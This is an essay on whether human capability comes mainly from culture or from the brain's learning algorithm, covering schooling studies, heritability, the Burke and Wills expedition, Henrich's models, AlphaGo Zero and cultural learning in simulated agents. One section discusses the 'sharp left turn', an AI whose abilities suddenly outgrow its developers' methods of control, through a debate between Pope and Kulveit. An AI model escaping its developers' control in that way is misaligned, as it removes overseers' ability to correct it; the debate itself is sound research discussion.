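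Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole later separated the effects of schooling and literacy among the Vai of Liberia. Some Vai men learn to read a local script at home, without going to school. Scribner and Cole found that people who had been to school did better on this kind of logic problem and explained their answers better, but that reading the Vai script made no such difference, so the advantage came from something about school other than literacy.

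In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that adults in Brazil with little or no schooling reasoned more accurately from unfamiliar statements when the researchers set the problem on another planet. If everyone agrees that the bears in a problem are imaginary, a person can't object that they have never seen them. If so small a change helps, the villagers probably had the capacity for this kind of reasoning all along. They may have lacked only the habit, which schools teach constantly, of answering a question from the information in it and ignoring everything else.

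Such a habit, like a list of number words, would be easy to supply to a machine that already understood language, but algebra would take longer.

### What heritability leaves out

People usually reply that IQ is highly heritable. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If the scores of identical twins correlate at 0.85 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, the simplest method doubles the difference of 0.30 to get a heritability of 60 per cent. In 2010 Claire Haworth and colleagues pooled data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and found that the heritability of general ability rose from 41 per cent at age nine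 to 66 per cent at seventeen.

A figure of 66 per cent means that genes account for about two-thirds of the differences in intelligence between people, not two-thirds of any one person's intelligence. It doesn't measure the effect of anything that everyone has in common. Nearly all the twins in such studies had gone to school for years, spoke a full language and lived with a family, and very few had spent their early years in places like the Bucharest institutions.

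IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so their variance is 225. Suppose genetic differences account for 144 of that, which makes heritability 144/225, or 64 per cent. Suppose also that school adds 20 points to everyone's score. If nobody went to school, the average would fall by 20, but the differences between people would stay the same, so heritability would still be 64 per cent. A researcher who knew only the heritability could not tell whether a society had schools.

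If a random half of the people went to school, the 20-point gap between the halves would add 100 to the variance. Heritability would fall to 144/325, or 44 per cent, though nobody's genes had changed. So heritability can be high partly because a society has given everyone much the same upbringing.

Average IQ scores in the United States rose by about three points a decade for most of the twentieth century, far too fast for evolution to explain much of the rise. Researchers still disagree about how much of it was a real gain in intelligence, and longer schooling is only one of the likely causes.

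Genes can also act through culture. A child who finds reading slightly easier than other children do may read more, choose friends who read and get harder books from teachers. Twin studies count the whole resulting advantage as genetic, although most of it might never appear without books. This may be one reason heritability rises with age, because older children have more say in how they spend their time.

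Heritability does show that differences between brains matter a lot when upbringings are broadly similar. This gives some support to the view that the learning algorithm is important. It also suggests that ordinary differences between homes have fairly small effects, though not zero. In 2015, Kenneth Kendler and colleagues reported on 436 pairs of Swedish brothers in which one was raised by the biological parents and the other by an adoptive family, usually a better-educated one. At about 18, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher on average. An AI builder with the right algorithm might therefore gain only a little by replacing an adequate upbringing with an excellent one, but twin studies don't measure what would happen with no upbringing at all.

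## Stranded explorers, lost tools and the claim that culture made humans capable

A few disastrous expeditions suggest how an able adult would manage without the right culture, which twin studies can't show. The explorers ran out of supplies in places where other people were raising families.

### Starving on nardoo

In August 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke set out from Melbourne to cross Australia from south to north. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, he had no experience of exploring, but his expedition was one of the most expensive in the country's history. Burke, William John Wills, John King and Charles Gray reached the swamps near the north coast in February 1861. Gray died on the way back. The other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek, in the desert interior, on 21 April, about nine hours after the men waiting there had given up and left. They tried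 to walk out to the south-west, but found no water and turned back.

The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave the explorers fish and a kind of bread made from nardoo. The men liked the bread but didn't know where the flour came from. Wills looked for a nardoo tree, but nardoo is a small fern with leaves like clover, and people gather its hard, pea-shaped spore cases from the dry mud after the plant has died. King noticed some by chance on 17 May, and for a while the men thought they were saved. They pounded the spore cases with a stone from a deserted shelter and ate four or five pounds a day between them, but they kept getting weaker. Near the end Wills wrote that "starvation on nardoo is by no means very unpleasant", since it satisfied his appetite. He and Burke died within days of each other, around the end of June.

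Philip Clarke's chapter in the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023) explains what they were missing. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that deprives the body of vitamin B1, and a serious lack of that vitamin causes beriberi, which damages the nerves and heart. Local women pounded the spore cases, washed the flour with water and baked it. Cooking destroys most thiaminases, but the medical review *Wernicke’s encephalopathy* reports that the one in nardoo can withstand high temperatures, so the washing seems to matter. A hungry man can't taste the enzyme, and he gets weaker too slowly to tell which step he left out.

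This explanation is plausible but not certain. According to the museum, Burke and Wills ate the plants raw, but Wills mentioned nardoo porridge in his journal and King remembered boiling the seeds. The idea that they didn't soak the flour long enough is speculation, according to the medical review. The men were also exhausted and badly dressed for freezing nights, and Gray died before any of them tried nardoo.

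Two other members of the expedition, Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson, did better. When they got lost, an Aboriginal guide called Dick left them with local people and went for help. They lived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day, and the doctor who reached them found McPherson apparently gathering nardoo and Lyons baking it into cakes. King also survived, by joining the Yandruwandha after his companions died. He shot birds for them, and they gave him fish and nardoo. He still suffered lasting nerve damage and died at 33.

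So the explorers lacked teachers as well as knowledge. Burke distrusted the Yandruwandha, and once refused their gift of fish and ordered King to fire his revolver. Clarke argues that an experienced Aboriginal guide would have greatly improved the men's chances. The recipe for nardoo would take only a few sentences to explain, but the men shared no language with anyone who knew it.

### From lost explorers to a theory of culture

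In his public lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2016) used the Burke and Wills expedition to argue that intelligence does not explain why humans have been so successful. The explorers couldn't find water reliably, hunt well, or make traps, spears or fish hooks, all of which any local adolescent could do. Henrich concluded that neither instinct nor "general intelligence bailed them out".

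In *Culture*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd makes the same argument using Sir John Franklin's voyage to find the Northwest Passage. Franklin sailed for the Arctic in 1845, and his entire crew of 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. *Cultural evolution* (2015), a handbook chapter, calls the expedition the best-equipped in the history of British polar exploration.

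In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) generalize from such cases. They accept that people may be cleverer than other animals, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. People manage by copying someone who is skilled, successful or healthy, or whom others already watch. Occasionally a learner improves on the original, by luck or by thought, and others copy the improvement. Over many generations, a group can end up with a method that works well even though nobody in it knows why.

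One example is bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that long washing and toasting make the root edible, but that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time. A clever cook who skipped half the washing would save hours and notice nothing wrong for years, so faithfully copying the whole process is safer here than thinking for oneself.

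The stories of lost explorers are weaker evidence than the theory's supporters suggest. People remember the expeditions that ended badly, and the men in them were ill and frightened. Franklin's crew was also far larger than the small groups in which Inuit hunted. And three starving men had six weeks to match what the Yandruwandha and their ancestors had developed over centuries, partly by reasoning, so the comparison isn't a fair test of human reasoning.

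The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people's reasoning accounts for much of their capability. Plants and animals have defences such as poison, shells and speed, which change only as fast as evolution allows. Pinker (2013), in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, argues that people overcome these defences by thinking about cause and effect. His earlier paper *The cognitive niche* lists weapons, traps and the detoxification of plants among the results. A hunter who understands that deer avoid people can work out how to drive them towards an ambush without waiting for somebody to do it by accident.

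Pinker agrees that people learn from one another. On his account, language evolved partly because it lets people share what they have worked out without losing it themselves. The disagreement is about where improvements come from. If they come mostly from insight, a better brain should speed up progress greatly. But if they come mostly from copying and keeping lucky accidents, a single brilliant learner would gain little until it had a culture to copy from.

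### What people invent and what they copy

In 2002 a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children a similar problem in 2011, with a sticker in the bucket and a pipe cleaner to bend. Children aged three to five almost never thought of making a hook, although four-year-olds could pick out a ready-made hook as the right tool. Letting children handle the materials first didn't help. Once an adult had shown them how to make a hook, even the youngest did it easily. Without any help, eight-year-olds did about as well as adults.

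The experiment shows that small children are much worse at inventing than at copying. The eight-year-olds did invent hooks, but they had also had several more years of coat hooks, craft lessons and fishing games. Nobody can tell how much of their advantage over the younger children came from brain growth and how much from seeing how other people use hooks.

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technology can improve without anyone understanding it. They built a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each, and asked students to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five tries, and the next student in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

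Moving all the weights towards the centre makes the wheel easier to spin, but putting one further out can also help if it starts high enough to push the wheel as it falls. By the end of the chains the wheels were much faster, but the students were no better at predicting which of two new wheels would win. The design had therefore improved without the students understanding it any better.

In other chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, but the wheels didn't improve any faster. Most theories covered only one of the two effects, and students who inherited such a theory tended to explore that effect and neglect the other, so a bad explanation from a teacher can be worse than none.

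François Osiurak and colleagues think that *technical reasoning* (the ability to work out how physical objects will act on one another) is essential to the growth of technology. When they partially repeated the experiment in 2021, understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. They concluded that people mainly get inspiration from others, and need technical reasoning to understand and improve it. The two results are hard to reconcile, but both experiments used adults who already knew a lot about wheels and weights. Derex's students also chose what to try and kept what worked, which takes some intelligence even without a correct theory.

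Craftsmen seem to fall somewhere between these views. When Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza men about the bows they make, the men understood some of the mechanics well but missed other parts. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes most learning as a mixture of trial and error and help from others, and argues that trial and error works best inside something like an apprenticeship. A machine might need both good reasoning and a stock of half-understood designs to reason about.

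### Why Tasmania had so few tools

If culture depends on many people copying one another, a group that becomes small and isolated should lose some of what it knows. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there with a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait in Victoria had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. According to Henrich, Tasmanians had lost or never developed bone tools, fishing and warm fitted clothing. He thinks inborn differences are unlikely to explain the smaller toolkit.

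His model, published in 2004, supposes that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. The average skill in the group then changes each generation by

Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, *α* is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and *β* is how much learners vary. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few get lucky or have a good idea. The next generation copies the best learner, who is likely to be more skilled when there are more learners.

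If *α* is 7 and *β* is 1, skill holds steady in a group of about 616 people, rises by about 1.2 units a generation in a group of 2,000, and falls by about 0.2 in a group of 500. A harder skill, with an *α* of 8, needs a group of nearly 1,700 to hold steady. The same islanders could therefore get better at making simple spears while forgetting how to make nets, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

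Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed this argument in 2016, objecting that real people don't all copy the best person available. If children copy only their parents, or everyone copies the majority, a larger group gains no advantage. They also questioned what it means to call a toolkit complex, and cited several studies of foragers in which larger populations did not have more complicated tools.

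In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied that the original model already allowed for people learning from their parents. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. Skill changes more slowly, but the group size at which it starts to fall stays the same. Group size stops mattering only if *p* is zero. They cite evidence that foragers do learn first from their parents and later from anyone noticeably better, such as a great hunter.

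This answers the first objection well. Their answer on population size is less satisfying. They say the number that matters is how many people share knowledge, including through contact with neighbouring groups, rather than how many a census would count. The theory predicts this, but the number of people sharing knowledge is very hard to measure, which makes it easy to explain away a study that finds no effect.

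Laboratory tests are more convincing. In one that Henrich ran with Michael Muthukrishna, 100 people tried to reproduce a picture with complicated image-editing software. Each then wrote up to two pages of advice for the next generation, whose members could learn from either one person or five. After ten generations, the worst performer with five teachers was better than the best performer with one. In a second experiment, the first generation were experts, and their skill faded faster and further among people with one teacher. Outside the laboratory, a study of ten societies in Oceania, a small sample, found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complicated ones.

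Isolation may not explain the Tasmanian toolkit. Some archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and other fatty foods were a better use of their time. The anthropologist Dwight Read has argued that foragers' toolkits depend more on their environment and how often they move. In their reply, Henrich's team set the Tasmanian case aside and said that little in the theory depends on it. A group can lose skills because too few people are learning them, whether or not that happened in Tasmania. This kind of loss would be much less of a problem for machines, since their owners can copy the weights exactly.

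### Whether other animals build on what they inherit

Many animals learn from one another. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which bumblebees learned to pull a string for food by watching a trained bee. The technique spread through most of the colony's foragers, although almost no bee could discover it alone. The bees seem to copy by ordinary association, having learned that other bees are a sign of food.

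Two experiments published in 2024 cast doubt on researchers' earlier view that only people could learn from others what they could never have invented by themselves. In one, Alice Bridges and colleagues built a puzzle box that a bumblebee could open only by pushing one tab aside before another, with no reward for the first step. Untrained bees that had the box for weeks never opened it. The researchers had to train the first demonstrators with an extra reward, but about a third of the bees that then fed alongside them learned both steps.

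In the same month, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary had spent three months with a peanut vending machine without working out how to use it. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and another fourteen learned to do it over the next three months. This is a far better result than the 10 per cent that chimpanzees scored on the copying tasks set by Herrmann's team, perhaps because these chimpanzees had months to watch and could learn from other chimpanzees.

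But in both cases a human invented the technique. The animals could inherit a skill they couldn't have invented, but nobody saw them improve it and pass on the improvement. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that some animal traditions do accumulate, and that human culture differs because it is open-ended. Whale songs and ant colonies can get only so complicated, whereas people can keep combining old ideas into new ones without any obvious limit.

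If so, copying is only part of what made human culture possible. Singh and colleagues add inventiveness, an interest in what others are doing, deliberate communication and the ability to think about the distant future. Long apprenticeships depend on that last ability. In the New Guinean village of Langda, boys began learning to make stone adzes at 12 or 13 and could need ten years or more to reach the highest level of skill.

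Social life may matter as much as any mental ability. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that foragers live in unusually fluid groups. Families camp with people they aren't related to and often move between camps, so ideas can spread widely and be combined with others. In their view, evolution refined teaching and accurate copying because people already lived this way. *Through Time and Across Traits*, a review of theories of human evolution, lists cultural learning alongside rival explanations such as better food, long-distance running and social scheming, so researchers have not settled on culture as the main cause.

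### Pope's account of the sudden rise

Human abilities grew extraordinarily fast by evolutionary standards. Some AI researchers see this as a warning that an AI could make a similar leap, which they call the *sharp left turn*, in which its abilities suddenly outgrow its developers' methods of control. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that culture explains the human leap and that no similar leap is coming in AI.

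Most animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they have learned is lost when they die. Only their genes carry over, and natural selection changes those a little in each generation. Once human parents could pass on even a small part of what they had learned, each generation could start from better information than the last. This didn't require brains to suddenly get better at learning.

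Pope supports the argument with a rough calculation. Suppose that a brain makes two updates a second, where an update is a small change in response to experience, and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

for one person. If only one in 10,000 survives in the culture, about 126,000 remain, while the genes have had one update. Pope rounds this down and says that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

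The result depends on treating the two kinds of update as equally valuable. One brain update might slightly strengthen the memory of a neighbour's face, whereas a genetic update is the outcome of thousands of whole lives and affects many genes at once. If *c* is the value of a surviving brain update compared with a genetic one, culture is 126,000 × *c* times as fast. Pope assumes *c* is at least 1, because brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution does, but gives no measurement.

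Information theory offers one way to compare the speeds of culture and evolution. The physicist David MacKay calculated that, in an idealized sexual species, selection can add up to roughly the square root of *G* bits of information per generation, where *G* is the number of bits in the genome that matter. If *G* is 100 million, that is about 10,000 bits. If each surviving brain update counts as one bit, culture would be only about 13 times as fast as evolution at its fastest. The figure of one in 10,000 is also a guess, and the calculation doesn't account for millions of children learning the same things.

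Still, the general conclusion is fairly robust. Even if *c* were only a thousandth, culture would be more than a hundred times faster. Its speed is also clear without the calculation, since people went from the first farms to spacecraft in about 12,000 years, which is only 600 generations of the length Pope uses.

The timing is a bigger problem. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time its technology changed slowly. A commenter replied to Pope that there have been at least two jumps, one when modern humans overtook their relatives and another after farming began. Pope's account explains the first much better than the second, because people had been passing on knowledge long before they farmed. Henrich's model may explain the second, since farming supports more people, and more people keep and improve more skills.

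Pope concludes that AI development already avoids the main inefficiency of human evolution. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, whereas each evolved brain ran for billions of steps and then what it had learned was lost. AIs therefore have no comparable pool of wasted learning that they could suddenly start using. Pope still thinks AI capabilities could rise fast if AIs do AI research or gather their own training data, but expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave humans.

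This weakens Byrnes's argument that farming, science and rockets show how powerful the brain's learning algorithm is. If Pope is right, they also show how much many generations can achieve with a modest algorithm. However, a brain-like AI could start by reading what those generations wrote.

### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, considers Pope's history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Passing on what a brain has learned is so useful that many ways of doing it have evolved. Animals teach and imitate, mothers send chemical signals to their unborn young, and beavers leave dams to their descendants. In two areas of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes these *mirror neurons* as a sign that monkeys already had the equipment for large-scale copying. If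 so, it is strange that such a large benefit went unused until humans appeared.

Kulveit suggests that something else may have changed and made it worthwhile to pass on more. Culture might itself be a second kind of evolution, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and the most successful survive. He imagines a world in which an ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell. Every ape in that world could have had plenty of capacity to copy, but nothing would have happened until one stumbled on the string, causing a jump with no gradual build-up. Kulveit argues that since we don't know the real trigger, we can't rule out something similar in AI.

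Pope replied that the animals' channels are saturated, meaning they already carry about as much as they can. They give each generation a head start over what its genes alone would provide, but that head start stays the same from one generation to the next.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose each generation discovers 100 useful things and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If half survives, the stock of knowledge levels off at 200. If 90 per cent survives, it levels off at 1,000, and at 99 per cent it reaches 10,000. It grows forever only if nothing is lost. So a species can teach its young for millions of years and still know little, as Kulveit's examples require, while another that forgets slightly less ends up knowing far more.

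The same arithmetic counts against Pope. The small step from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the stock by ten. Smooth improvements in brains could therefore produce an abrupt rise in what a species can do, and something similar might happen once AIs can build reliably on one another's work. Pope's reply explains why the other animals stayed where they were, but not what unblocked the channel for humans.

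Monkeys have plenty of mirror neurons but rarely copy new actions, so mirror neurons are a poor reason to think that monkeys could have done the same. Language is a better candidate for what changed, because it lets people pass on things they can't demonstrate, such as where to find water in a drought or what happened to someone who ate a certain root.

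## Go programs and simulated agents that learn without human examples

A learner with nobody to warn it about a poisonous root may find out only by eating one. In the board game Go, however, mistakes do almost no harm, so a program can make millions of them while it learns. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. People have played Go for thousands of years, and future professionals usually start as children, with strong teachers and a huge collection of recorded games to study.

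In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. It had first learned by imitating human experts and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned without any human games. It used only *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by a reward signal, and was rewarded for winning.

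### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's two main parts in detail. One is a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move (*p*) and an estimate of who will win (*v*), from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

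The other part is a search that looks ahead. Before each move it explores 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. At every step it follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *U*, where *U* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the move has led to so far, *P* is the probability the network first gave the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a high *P* that the search hasn't tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks each time the search tries it. The search therefore increasingly focuses on moves that lead to good positions. The program usually plays the move it has tried most.

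At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, *z*, which is 1 or −1. For every position in the game, the program stores the winner and the share of attention the search gave to each move (*π*). Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part is large when the network misjudged the winner. The second is large when the network gave low probabilities to the moves the search preferred. So the search acts as the network's teacher, and the network learns to guess immediately what the search needed 1,600 steps to find. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search provides better lessons.

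This works even when the network starts with random weights, because the rules provide information it can learn from. Near the end of a game, the search can reach finished positions and score them exactly. Once the network can evaluate positions close to the end, the search can use those evaluations to assess earlier positions.

### Sixty-seven careers in three days

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours it could handle influence and territory, and after 36 it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to none.

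DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same learning method but had started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs. The comparison therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of the human games, but they evidently gave Master no lasting advantage.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict human moves. It played better than the self-taught program at first and remained better at predicting people's moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

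AlphaGo Zero rediscovered part of Go culture and then departed from it. Go players have worked out standard sequences for the corners of the board, called *joseki*, and five common ones appeared in the program's games as it trained. At 47 hours, the one it played most often was a corner invasion that professionals also use, but it later played a variation that was new to them more often. It also learned things in a different order from humans. Beginners soon learn about ladders, which are chases that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later.

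Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe this as accumulating thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. But the program also practiced far more than a person could. A professional who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000 games, so 4.9 million games is about 67 careers, or one every 64 minutes. The 40-day run equals nearly 400 careers. AlphaGo Zero learned much less from each game than a person does, and made up for it by playing much faster.

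The program needed many more games than a person who inherits Go culture, but far fewer than people played in developing that culture. If a million people played one game a week, they would play 26 million games a year, so people have surely played far more than the program's 4.9 million. We still don't know how a human brain would compare, because nobody has tried to reach professional strength from the rules alone.

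### From Go to everything else

In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero to argue that a machine could rebuild a culture's knowledge without teachers. He says that even the most talented person could not beat a low-ranked professional after reinventing Go alone, yet AlphaGo Zero passed the best professionals in three days. So what limits a person without culture need not limit a machine. He also says that civilization must have taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since nobody else was there to teach it. If a program could teach itself Go, he sees no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass people at reasoning, doing science or learning from online papers.

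Yudkowsky also doubts that many minds are always better than one. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a game where they discussed their moves online with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky thinks this suggests that people combine their thinking inefficiently, which would leave plenty of room for a single machine to do better. But Kasparov had grown up with chess books and excellent trainers, so his win is little evidence of what a mind could do without culture.

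The inference depends on general reasoning being enough like Go. Yudkowsky thinks that learners differ by degrees in how wide a range of problems they can handle, and he illustrates this with a coin. Laplace's rule says that after *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads next time is

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

A predictor using this rule can learn any coin's bias, but if the coin alternates between heads and tails, the predictor will keep giving heads a probability of about one-half, while a person soon sees the pattern. The person is the more general learner, and a machine might be more general still.

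A more general learner starts with fewer assumptions, so it usually needs more experience, as the same example shows. If a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, a predictor with that figure built in gives the right probability from the first flip, whereas Yudkowsky says Laplace's rule needs a couple of hundred flips to get close. This hardly matters for coins or Go, where experience is quick to gather, but if each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been an experiment lasting a day, they would have taken more than 13,000 years, or about 13 years with a thousand machines working in parallel.

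Go also differs from most of life in three ways. Its rules are exact, so the program could simulate the result of any move perfectly without making it. Every game has a clear winner, and the program could start again after losing. The explorers at Cooper Creek had none of these advantages when they prepared their nardoo. Silver and colleagues accept that their method applies most directly to competitive two-player games in which both players can see everything that matters.

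Self-play also gave the program an opponent of its own strength at every stage. Even when both players moved at random, one of them won, so the program could learn from its first game. A task like building a radio doesn't provide this early feedback, because random attempts all fail.

DeepMind's later program MuZero relaxed one of these requirements. It learned a model of the game and used that model to search, so its search didn't need built-in rules. But it still practised in the real game, which always gave it a correct score.

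A machine could not work out some cultural knowledge, such as Brazilian tax law, from first principles, even with a perfect simulator of physics. Yudkowsky's AGI Zero would be able to read, though, so this is a problem only for a machine cut off from human culture altogether.

AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that vast amounts of practice can replace a cultural inheritance where practice is fast, uses few resources and is easy to score. Some work outside games also meets these conditions, since computers can check proofs and test programs. AlphaGo Zero is much weaker evidence about farming, medicine or getting along with colleagues.

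### Agents that learn from earlier agents

Each new version of AlphaGo Zero started with the previous version's weights. Some researchers have instead built simulated agents that learn like children, from what others do and say.

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues put agents in a three-dimensional world containing coloured spheres. An agent gained a point for entering a sphere in the right order and lost one for entering a sphere out of order. The order changed each time, and with five spheres a random guess was right one time in twelve. For part of the training, the agent could watch a scripted expert move through the spheres in the right order.

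Agents that trained without an expert scored zero. Most of their guesses lost points, so they learned to avoid the spheres. Agents that trained with an expert first learned to follow it, then to remember its route after it had gone. Eventually they could find the correct order of the spheres by experimenting, without an expert. They also did better than the expert, which always went through the centre of each sphere even though touching the edge was enough.

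The researchers measured how much an agent depended on the expert with the formula

½ × (*A*<sub>full</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E* + ½ × (*A*<sub>half</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>)/*E*

where *E* is the expert's score and the three *A*s are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets everything scores 0.75, because it gets full marks in the first test and half marks in the second. One that remembers the route scores close to 1. As training went on, the measure rose to 0.75 and then towards 1, but it fell back towards 0 once the agents could manage equally well alone. They had needed a demonstrator in order to become independent of one. A learning algorithm that was better at exploring might not have needed the demonstrator in the first place.

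Bhoopchand and colleagues call the agents' ability to imitate a "cognitive gadget", after Cecilia Heyes's theory, because the agents learned it by pursuing their own rewards. But the ability appeared only when the researchers added a separate training objective that made the agents track the expert's position. Without that objective, the agents ignored the expert and scored zero. The result suggests a compromise between Heyes and Tomasello, in which a learner can learn to imitate but needs some built-in tendency to pay attention to others.

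The agents also copied experts' mistakes. When an expert took a wrong route, the agents kept following that route even after the expert had left. They had trained only with nearly perfect experts, so their training had not taught them to stop copying a bad one.

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, asked whether skill could build up over several generations. They compared a series of short-lived learners with one long-lived learner that had the same total experience. Matching the experience makes this a good test of whether culture adds anything, because any learner may improve with more practice.

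The tasks were learning a sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order on a small grid, and finding a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden. In one version of the experiment, every generation started from random weights. At first, new agents could always watch the best member of the previous generation, though they got no reward for copying it. The researchers gradually took this access away, so the new agents had to learn to act alone.

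Successive generations of learners did better than a lone learner on all three tasks. On the digit task, one handover was enough to beat a lone learner trained for the length of five generations. On the route task, it took two generations, and later ones added little.

Cook and colleagues think the lone learners settled too early on what they had learned first, because resetting part of a lone learner's network also helped, though resetting and generations worked best together. So some of the benefit of generations came from each new learner starting fresh, which compensates for a weakness in the learning algorithm. A brain-like AI that could keep learning flexibly might gain less from being part of a series of generations.

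In another version the weights stayed fixed, and the agents passed on only what they had picked up during a short episode. They had first been trained to learn from others by watching a helper that could see the right answers but was designed to make some mistakes. If the helper was too accurate, the agents relied on copying and explored too little, and if it was too erratic, they never learned to copy. They did best with a helper that was usually right, and in the digit task they later outperformed the helpers that had trained them.

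Later work has used more varied tasks and teaching. In *Language and Experience* (2025), agents passed partial knowledge of ten video games down through ten generations. They improved in every game that the first generation hadn't already mastered, sometimes nearly mastering a game by the second generation. In two games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones, partly because each learner had only one teacher. Henrich and Muthukrishna found a similar weakness in people with a single teacher.

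*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) describes agents that searched for rewards in a space whose layout could change. Simple cues from an expert's behaviour were enough for the agents to build flexible knowledge of the space, and they didn't have to work out what the expert was thinking. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) applies similar ideas to language models by turning training problems into conversations between a student and a teacher.

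These experiments show that machines can accumulate knowledge by watching one another, and that this can work better than having one agent practise for a long lifetime. The tasks are tiny compared with human culture, and people designed the first experts or helpers in several of them. But a generation of simulated agents can pass very quickly, so a population of capable machines might build a culture much faster than people did.

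### Sutton, Patel and the seal hunters

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers pay too much attention to imitation. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview published by Patel, he said that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that nobody gives them examples of how to move their eyes. He argued that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. He also argued that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

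Patel replied with Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunters, who have to imitate their elders because nobody could work out alone how to catch a seal and prepare the meat safely. Sutton agreed with this account but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

Sutton and Patel seem to disagree mainly about what "small" means. Imitation may need little extra machinery, since people separated from chimpanzees only recently in evolutionary terms. Animals, by contrast, have learned by trial and error for hundreds of millions of years. But the effects of imitation are enormous. Chimpanzees are also good at trial and error, yet none has built a kayak. Sutton may be right about what will take the most engineering work, even if Patel is right about what made people capable.

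Sutton gave a more careful version of his view in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He called learning from others "extremely important" but denied that it works like the training of a language model. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say so. The child has to find those movements by experiment. This is a good point about how people imitate, but it doesn't make culture any less necessary, because the child still has to learn the capital's name from other people.

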